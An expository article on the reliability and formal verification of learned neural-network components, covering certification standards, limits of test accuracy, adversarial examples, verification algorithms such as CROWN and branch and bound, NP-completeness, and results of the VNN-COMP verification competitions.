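# Reliability and Verification of Learned Deep Learning Components

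## What a learned component is and why ordinary software assurance does not fit it

A learned component is a trained neural network that performs a function inside a larger system. For example, it may find pedestrians in a car's camera images or advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The software around it is usually conventional, and engineers have had decades to work out how to gain confidence in such software. They call this work assurance. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as providing justified confidence that people can rely on a product.

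Reliability is the probability that a component does its required job for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Verification means showing that a component satisfies a written specification, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Formal verification shows this by mathematical proof. A component can satisfy a bad specification and still fail in use, or work reliably for years without anyone having written down what it should do.

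A car with automatic emergency braking might use a neural network to mark pedestrians in its camera images and a hand-written rule to decide, from those marks, whether to brake. The rule might be to brake fully if a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car would reach them in less than 1.5 seconds.

### What a network computes

A network turns one list of numbers into another. For the detector, the input list holds the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of many units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A whole layer computes y = ReLU(Ax + b), where x is the incoming list, A the table of weights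 and b the list of biases. The output y becomes the input of the next layer.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. So the network returns the larger of its two inputs, which can be proved in one line. Bollig then keeps the same structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to compute the maximum with a small error. But for −5 and −3, all three weighted sums are negative and ReLU turns them into zeros. The network then returns only its final bias, 0.07, although the true maximum is −3.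 The first three tests did not reveal this error, and few readers would spot it from the network's 13 weights and biases.

A pedestrian detector has millions of such numbers, and nobody chooses them. Developers collect images, label the pedestrians in them, and define a loss that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Training starts from arbitrary weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) stresses that developers do not write the resulting rules and can influence them only indirectly, by changing the data, the input features or the number of layers.

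A network's layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, that later layers or tasks work from. In image networks the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to things like noses and wheels. The part of a network that produces the representation is the encoder, and a task that developers train on top of an existing encoder is a downstream task. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, for example, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a network of about a billion weights, trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube, left it unchanged, and trained a small classifier on its last layer to tell cars from everything else. A carmaker could build a pedestrian detector the same way, and most of its weights would then come from training that was not aimed at detecting pedestrians.

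### How engineers assure the braking rule

The procedure for assuring a hand-written rule is well settled, and standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles describe it in detail. It begins with written requirements, which DO-178C says must be accurate, unambiguous, consistent and verifiable, among other things (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). For software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must trace each system requirement through more detailed software requirements to specific source code and tests. They must also trace the code and tests back to the requirements. Code that matches no requirement counts as a finding against the developer even if it works correctly.

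A second engineer then reviews the code, and testers write unit tests from the requirements, covering a pedestrian 1.4, exactly 1.5 and 1.6 seconds away, and an empty road. While the tests run, a tool records structural coverage, meaning which statements and branches of the program they exercise. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the purpose is to show that the requirements-based tests are adequate or to identify where they need refining. If no test reaches a branch, a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there.

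Coverage is informative only if inputs that exercise the same part of the code either all fail or all succeed, an assumption that *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) states explicitly. This is quite believable for the braking rule, because all times below 1.5 seconds trigger the same instruction. A handful of tests can therefore represent the whole range.

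A hand-written rule can still be a bad one. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To guard against false alarms, another rule delayed braking for one second when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. These faults are grave, but each can be stated in one sentence. Investigators could find them in the design, and Uber later changed the rules on position history and emergency braking.

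### Where each step fails for the detector

The first difficulty is stating the requirement. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the usual form of the verification problem, which is to decide, given a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of outputs, whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. An input in X whose output violates ψ is a counterexample. For the braking rule, X is "pedestrian in path, under 1.5 seconds" and ψ is "full braking". For the detector, X would have to be the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that set down. Bollig remarks, about telling dogs from cats, that anyone who could write down such a definition would probably not need the network.

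Engineers have tried to get around this. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four more. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suspect that rules alone cannot capture such human categories and that examples are needed as well. They recommend partial specifications where possible, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. Such a check can remove some false alarms, but it doesn't help when the detector misses a person.

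*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit and mathematically imprecise specification. It is also incomplete by nature, because a set of labelled images gives the right answers for those images but doesn't specify what the network should do with a new one.

Traceability is also a poor fit for learned components. Cofer (2023) states in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aerospace supplier Collins, that neither the layers, neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that engineers could trace to specific requirements. A network's code only multiplies and adds, and it would be the same if the weights were trained to recognise something else. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), engineers who build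 these systems said that when one misses a performance target, it is hard to find the source of the problem in the mixture of learned models and ordinary code. They also said that trace links must now extend to datasets, models and driving scenarios.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether individual units in a network have distinct meanings. They compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that most strongly activated a random combination of units. The images in a group resembled one another just as much in both cases; handwritten digits, for instance, shared a certain stroke or loop. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units. If so, the network has no natural piece, such as a unit that stands for "leg", that a reviewer could check and approve separately.

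Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a learned component, but nearly worthless. The braking rule has branches, whereas the detector sends every image through the same sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLUs. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code. Coverage also assumes that inputs following the same path are handled alike, but the detector can read one image correctly and disastrously misread another along the same path. Researchers have therefore proposed coverage measures that count activated neurons instead of lines of code.

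A reviewer also cannot assume that a change to a learned component has only local effects. Raising the threshold in the braking rule from 1.5 to 1.6 seconds changes the behaviour only for times between those values. But if the developers find the detector weak on wheelchair users, add a thousand images of them and retrain, every weight may change. Salay and colleagues note that retraining can yield a different network even when the training set is unchanged, and that a slightly different training set can alter the internal structure arbitrarily, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The new detector may be better at detecting wheelchair users but worse at detecting children in raincoats, and the developers need new evidence to find out.

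A pedestrian detector whose weights no longer change is hard to assure because, for most images, nobody can say in advance what it will output or exactly what it should output. Zietsman instead argues that aviation's methods break down because AI systems are non-deterministic. That is true of chatbots that sample their words, but the detector's arithmetic is fixed, so the same image should give the same output each time.

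A fair amount of the old procedure still applies. The program that carries out a learned component's multiplications is ordinary software. "Identify pedestrians the car must avoid harming" is a usable high-level requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard, and they can specify what data to collect and check that they got it. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to learned components. Some of these hardly matter, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Other techniques apply directly, including tests at boundary values and deliberate fault injection. But the techniques that still apply do not provide the old level of confidence, and no single newer method has replaced the missing ones. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concluded that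 formal verification, monitoring during operation and architectural constraints each meet only some certification objectives.

### What 99% accuracy means

Developers usually offer a test score instead of a specification. In a held-out test, they set aside part of the labelled data before training, run the trained network on it and count the correct answers. Suppose the detector gets 99% of 10,000 held-out images right.

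This result is a decent statistical estimate of accuracy, but it is not a proof, because a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any other. If the images are independent draws from some source, the true accuracy on that source very probably lies between 98.8% and 99.2%. Uncertainty about what this figure refers to is a larger concern than sampling error.

A 99% accuracy score is measured per image, not per journey or encounter with a pedestrian. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 1% error rate means 360 errors an hour. The score is the same however those errors are distributed. If they are scattered single frames, software that tracks objects over time may compensate for them all, but if thirty occur in a row as someone steps off the kerb, the car fails to detect that person for three seconds.

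The score is also an average, and Salay and colleagues observe that dangerous situations tend to be rare in the data. If 50 of the 10,000 images show people in reflective clothing at night, the detector could miss all of them and still score 99.5%.

Finally, the test images come from the same source as the training images, so the score holds only for images from that source. A difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US crash-testing body, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing in the dark, and varied its clothes and the street lighting (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one.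 Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, as road workers do. Yet the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The institute tested whole cars and could not determine why two of them failed, so the fault may lie in a sensor, a braking rule or a network. Whatever the cause, the Honda's good result in the standard test did not predict how it would perform in other conditions that drivers commonly meet.

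### The discovery of adversarial examples

Much of the research on these problems goes back to a finding that Szegedy and colleagues published in December 2013. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different answer. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and it was generally too slight for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, tiny changes made a well-known image classifier label every photograph an ostrich.

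"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a small network that read 98.5% of held-out handwritten digits correctly. Distortions averaging 0.065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on its own training images to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as strong made digits hardly readable to people, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. A network can therefore score well on a test and still fail on images close to almost every ordinary one, because these failures occupy small pockets that random testing will rarely hit. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the failures were not a quirk of one training run.

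A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because the networks are nearly linear. In a weighted sum over many thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can shift the total by a large amount if each has the same sign as its pixel's weight. They also used this explanation to derive a fast way of producing such examples.

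An engineer can learn little from adversarial examples about how often a detector will fail in normal traffic, because stray lighting and dirt on a lens are not chosen to cause errors. But adversarial examples did give engineers a property they could specify, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. This property, local robustness, requires the network's decision to stay the same for every input within a given small distance ε of a chosen input. The requirement is weak, since it covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen images, and a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would meet it everywhere. It is still exact enough to prove, and testing cannot establish it because it covers infinitely many inputs.

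## Proving that a property holds for every input in a region

To prove that the pedestrian detector is locally robust, an engineer must first choose the set X and the property ψ for the general verification problem of determining whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every input x in X. The set X might contain every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of a chosen photograph by at most ε. The property ψ might require the score for "pedestrian" to exceed the score for "no pedestrian".

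Programs that attempt such proofs, called verifiers, look for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property. If a verifier finds one, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Researchers use the terms of logic solvers and report a counterexample as SAT (satisfiable) and a proof as UNSAT (unsatisfiable). Verifiers often run out of time before reaching either result, which leaves the question open.

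Other properties besides robustness have the same form. In Bollig's example, a network that decides on loans must give the same decision to two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. He also describes equivalence, which requires a small network to choose the same class as a large one for every input in X, so that an engineer can safely replace one with the other. Both properties compare two runs, and a verifier can check them by treating the two networks, or two copies of one network, as a single larger network.

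A network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. At the four corners of the input square, y is 2, 2, 0 and 0. Testing more points would also give values of 2 or less, but the points between them would remain unchecked.

### Bound propagation

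The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation. It calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. Here both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct, but it doesn't settle whether y can exceed 2.5.

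The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, which lets both reach 2 at once. No input does this, since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. The error also compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared bounds for networks that read handwritten digits, once using a better method throughout and once substituting intervals in some intermediate layers. The substitution moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in one network and up to 792 in a deeper one.

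The better method was CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If a unit's weighted sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line runs from zero at l to u at u:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1. Substituting it for both units gives

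y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not account for. In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output, substituting lines layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the original inputs. The maximum of such a function over a box is easy to find.

Any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. A verifier uses these lower lines to find an upper bound on the output whenever a unit has a negative weight. If the example network computed h₁ − h₂ instead, a slope of 1 for h₂ would give an upper bound of 3, while a slope of 0.5 would give 2, the true maximum. α-CROWN refines the bound by adjusting the slopes with gradient search, much as training adjusts weights. It cannot tighten the bound of 3 on h₁ + h₂, because both units have positive weights, so the verifier uses only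 their upper lines, which are fixed.

All three methods are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved, because the ranges they compute contain every value the network can produce. They are not complete, because a complete verifier proves every true property given enough time, and all three fail to prove the true claim that y stays below 2.5.

### Branch and bound

The bound stays at 3 because the signs of the two sums are uncertain. A ReLU is unstable when its input range includes both negative and positive numbers, so it could either pass its input on (the active phase) or output zero (the inactive phase). A verifier can remove this uncertainty by considering the two cases separately.

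When x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so y is at most 2 and the property holds. When x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, but h₂ is still uncertain. The upper line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, y is 2x₁; otherwise, y is x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2. The property therefore holds for the whole region, and the true maximum of y is 2, which it reaches at the corner where both inputs are 1.

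This is branch and bound, which most modern verifiers use. It combines a bounding method with repeated splitting, and stops splitting wherever the bound is good enough. The example has four combinations of phases, but the proof needed only three cases. For ReLU networks the procedure can be made complete, because fixing every phase makes the output a linear function of the inputs on a region with flat sides. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then find the output's exact maximum. The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU, so fifty of them can produce more than 10¹⁵.

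A verifier can also use the conditions that a split imposes. When both sums are positive, y is 2x₁, which is the total of the two sums, so y cannot be negative. The limits on x₁ alone would allow y to fall to −2. β-CROWN finds such arguments automatically. To bound y from below, it subtracts a multiple β of each quantity that the split requires to be positive, then minimises the result over the whole box. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound, and a gradient search looks for the β that gives the tightest bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that this avoids solving a linear program for each case, so a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021, combines these methods.

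Another option is to split the input region. In the example, the bound x₁ + 2 proves the property for every x₁ up to 0.5. For x₁ between 0.5 and 1, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. This gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so one split proves the property without fixing the phase of any ReLU. Splitting inputs works well for a controller with a few inputs, but a camera image has too many pixels to halve each one's range in turn. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes PyRAT, a tool that splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

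### Logic solvers and integer programming

Complete verification began with general-purpose solvers. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) takes conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any values satisfy the combination. Bollig writes each ReLU as the condition that either z is zero or less and h is 0, or z is positive and h equals z. An engineer can then give the solver the limits on x₁ and x₂, the equations of the network and the condition y > 2.5. If the solver finds that no values fit, the property is proved.

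A solver that tried every combination of the "or" conditions would soon have too many cases to check. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, postpones choosing between cases. It extends the simplex method for linear programming by letting a candidate solution temporarily violate some of the ReLU conditions. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two phases only if repairs keep failing. Marabou, which several of the 2026 experiments use, is a successor to Reluplex.

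Integer programming handles the same choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the encoding. For a ReLU with input z and output h, it adds a second quantity s, which takes up the negative part of z, and a switch t:

z = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ M(1 − t), s ≤ Mt.

M is a bound on the absolute value of z, here 2. If t is 0, s must be 0 and h equals z. If t is 1, h must be 0. An integer-programming solver usually begins by letting t take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two conditions gives h + s ≤ 2, and since s is h − z, h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the upper line that CROWN uses. The solver therefore starts from the same bound of 3 and has to branch on the switches, just as branch and bound splits on phases.

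The encoding also gives a reason to combine these approaches. It requires a value of M for every unit, and a needlessly large M raises the upper line and loosens the starting bound. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses an integer-programming solver for some smaller networks, with bounds that α-CROWN has already tightened. NeuralSAT keeps the architecture of an SMT solver but uses approximate bounds to rule out cases.

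For ReLU networks, SMT and integer-programming methods are both sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The next section covers whether a particular program remains sound when it rounds numbers.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

No known verifier is fast on every network, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that none will be. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems.

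The usual way to prove that a problem is this hard is to show that it can express another problem already known to be. For ReLU networks the other problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false makes every bracket, or clause, of a formula true. Bollig works through this one:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

To turn the formula into a network, give each variable an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Within a clause, X contributes x to a sum, and "not X" contributes 1 − x. The network then computes

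1 − ReLU(1 − sum)

for each clause. If all three parts of a clause are false, the sum is 0 and the result is 0. If at least one is true, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. Adding up the results gives the number of true clauses. The inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 make all three clauses true and give a total of 3. With 1, 0, 1, 0 every part of the second clause is false, and the total is 2.

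There is a loophole, because a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the sum in each clause is 1.5 and every clause counts as true, whether or not the formula has a real solution. The network therefore needs another output for each input:

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x when x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x when x is larger, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange use a version with two ReLUs and the opposite sign. A verifier then checks whether any input makes all these extra outputs zero and the clause total equal to the number of clauses. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network is not much larger than the formula, so a verifier that worked in polynomial time on every network would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

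The problem also belongs to NP, because a list of which ReLUs are active can serve as evidence for a "yes" answer. With that list fixed, only a linear program remains, which is solvable in polynomial time.

Katz and colleagues announced the result in the Reluplex paper, but Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The original test for whether an input was close to 0 or 1 also accepted every number in between. The argument for membership in NP relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input could be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange fixed both mistakes, so the theorem still holds.

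They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Bollig's notes from April 2026 cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. They show that verification with a full logical specification language and a set of activations that includes these two is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. The notes list that problem as unresolved, so there may be no algorithm that always reaches an answer.

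Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Engineers ask the complementary question, whether a property holds for all inputs, which Bollig notes is coNP-complete. Every false property has a counterexample that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows how to give every true property a short proof.

### What worst-case hardness means for a trained network

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every complete verifier will be impractically slow on some networks. A particular network may still be practical to verify, because networks are not trained to encode logic puzzles and the difficulty also depends on the region. Suppose that in the example x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Both sums are then always positive, so no ReLU is unstable and y equals 2x₁. A single pass finds the exact maximum without splitting.

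Results on real networks are mixed. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, tested α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters. On 200 robustness questions from the TinyImageNet benchmark, the standard version found 43 counterexamples in about two seconds each and 131 proofs in about half a minute each. It had not settled the other 26 questions after six minutes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that α-CROWN proved a property of a large image network without any splitting.

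Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Marabou half an hour for each question about several networks that read handwritten digits. With a standard rule for choosing splits, it settled 370 of 500 questions about a network with two layers of 256 units, but only 183 of 500 about one with twenty layers of 20, even though the second network has fewer ReLUs. Looser bounds in deeper layers are a likely reason, though the benchmark questions may differ in other ways.

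So a network's size is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible, and the only reliable way to find out is to try. When a verifier runs out of time, the property may still be true, but the engineer has no proof to put into a safety argument. The theorem suggests that verifiers will always run out of time on some questions, however much they improve.

### Faster search and more memory in 2026

Much recent work tries to reduce the number of cases a verifier must check. The choice of which ReLU to split matters a great deal, particularly early in the search, because a bad split there makes the verifier do similar work twice. Most verifiers choose using a quick estimate, while lookahead branching first tries several splits and measures their effects. In Marabou, Davis and colleagues score a split by how many other ReLUs it makes stable in each of its two cases. If it stabilizes a ReLUs in one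 case and b in the other, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilizes five in each case scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in one case and one in the other scores only about 0.8, because the second case remains almost as hard as before.

These trials take time, so the verifier runs them only near the top of the search. They raised the total time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds on an easy question but cut it from 538 to 66 seconds on a hard one.

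Davis and Wu use similar trials to learn facts about the network. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU in each phase in turn and records what follows for the other ReLUs. If x₁ in the example were always at least 0.2, a negative x₁ + x₂ would force x₁ − x₂ to be positive. The verifier could then record that h₁ and h₂ are never both inactive, and skip that combination. It also uses these facts to shorten entries in its list of known dead ends, and a shorter entry rules out more cases.

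Engineers often ask many similar questions about one network, such as when searching for the largest ε at which a decision is still robust. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse dead ends from earlier questions in later ones. In the example, a negative x₁ + x₂ is a dead end in the search for y > 2.5, because y is then at most 2. It remains one if the input region shrinks or the threshold rises to 2.7, but not if the threshold falls to 1.5. Reuse is therefore sound only when the new question's input region and target outputs lie within those of the old question. When searching for the largest ε, engineers can therefore reuse dead ends only from questions about a larger ε than the current one.

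| Technique | Verifier | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead branching (Davis and colleagues) | Marabou | Activation-pattern properties, 235 questions settled | 30 | 47 |
| | Marabou | Digits, two layers of 256, 500 questions settled | 370 | 369 |
| | α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-100 images, 200 questions settled | 112 | 112 |
| Learned facts (Davis and Wu) | Marabou | Aircraft collision avoidance, proofs | 99 | 124 |
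| | Marabou | Digits, proofs | 102 | 137 |
| | α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet, proofs | 131 | 135 |
| Reused dead ends (Elsaleh and colleagues) | Marabou | Largest robust ε, 1,000 digits | 160 | 185 |
| | Marabou | Spacecraft docking, 491 questions settled | 489 | 491 |

The gains are uneven. Davis and colleagues report a 57% improvement, from 30 questions solved to 47, but this was with the depth parameter at 5. At 4 or 6, the method solved 36. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead mostly saved time, about 15 to 24% on proofs that needed branching. Learned facts helped Marabou find more proofs on every benchmark, though on one set of language networks it found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search order. Reusing dead ends nearly halved the average time on the spacecraft questions, from 84 to 44 seconds. But even with reuse, Marabou determined the largest robust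 ε for fewer than a fifth of the digits, on a network with only two hidden layers.

Memory is another limit, because standard tools have to fit the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large-model training and tested them on two processors. Splitting both the weights and the calculation between the processors halved the peak memory on each, from about 27 to 13.5 gigabytes, but the verifier then had to use intervals in some intermediate layers, which caused the large losses of precision described earlier. Splitting only the storage of the weights changed none of the bounds and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

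That second saving disappeared once branch and bound began. For one digit-recognition network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes for all the cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Spreading the weights over more processors doesn't reduce the memory needed for the slopes, so complete verification of larger networks will also require dividing the slopes.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

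Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Adversarial training, a common approach, adds adversarial examples to the training data. This makes such examples harder to find but does not guarantee that none remain. When Davis and Wu ran the standard version of α,β-CROWN on 200 properties of one adversarially trained image classifier, it proved 91 and found counterexamples to 100.

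Certified training optimizes a network directly for provable robustness. In its simplest form, it applies interval bound propagation to every training image. The training program puts a box of radius ε around the image and calculates a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on each other class's score. It then computes the loss from these bounds instead of the network's actual scores. The calculation consists of sums, products and ReLUs, so backpropagation works as usual. If the correct class's lower bound is higher than every other class's upper bound, the bounds prove that the network is robust for that image, and no search is necessary.

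However, training a network to lower a crude bound can make its outputs less accurate. Suppose a developer wanted to prove, using intervals alone, that y is at most 2.5 in the example. Multiplying all the first-layer weights by 0.625 would lower the interval bound from 4 to 2.5. It would also lower the true maximum from 2 to 1.25, so the network would be wrong at any input where the correct output is 2. Replacing the network with ReLU(2x₁) would give an exact interval bound of 2, but the new network would ignore x₂. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it would return 0, whereas the original returned 1.

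The same conflict occurs on a larger scale in image classifiers. Certified training discourages the use of features whose effects cancel in reality but add up under interval arithmetic, and it does so more strongly as ε grows. The resulting networks tend to classify fewer ordinary images correctly than networks trained for accuracy alone. Tighter bounds should reduce the conflict, but they make training slower. The tool CORA, for example, can train with zonotopes, shapes that capture some of the dependencies between units.

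The developer of a pedestrian detector would have to weigh a provable guarantee around some images against more missed pedestrians in unaltered ones. This choice may not be available if the detector is built on an existing encoder, because certified training has to change the weights used to compute the bounds, and most of those are in the encoder.

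## What proof tools have achieved and whether their proofs hold on real hardware

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a turn when another aircraft comes too close. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Katz and colleagues used these networks as the main test of their verifier, Reluplex, in 2017, and developers of later verifiers have kept using them.

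### The aircraft collision networks

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft reach the same altitude. That network scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score.

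Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks:

| Property | Situation | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed threshold |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | Never give "clear of conflict" the worst score |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not advise "clear of conflict" |
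| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | Not advise "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Advise "clear of conflict" |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Advise "clear of conflict" or weak left |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Advise a strong left turn |
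| 10 | Intruder far away, in another network | Advise "clear of conflict" |

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The field's annual competition now checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on one network, for a total of 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2025 three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor, so better graphics hardware doesn't explain all of the progress. In July 2026 three tools again settled every question, and one of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

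A quarter of the questions therefore have counterexamples. In most of these, which violate property 2, the system would rank every turn above "clear of conflict" and so advise an unnecessary turn.

ACAS Xu suits formal proof unusually well, for two reasons that don't apply to a pedestrian detector. Its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could write requirements as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. It also has only five inputs, few enough for a verifier to split the input region.

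### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related questions form a benchmark. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong verdict, and gets nothing if it reaches no verdict. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

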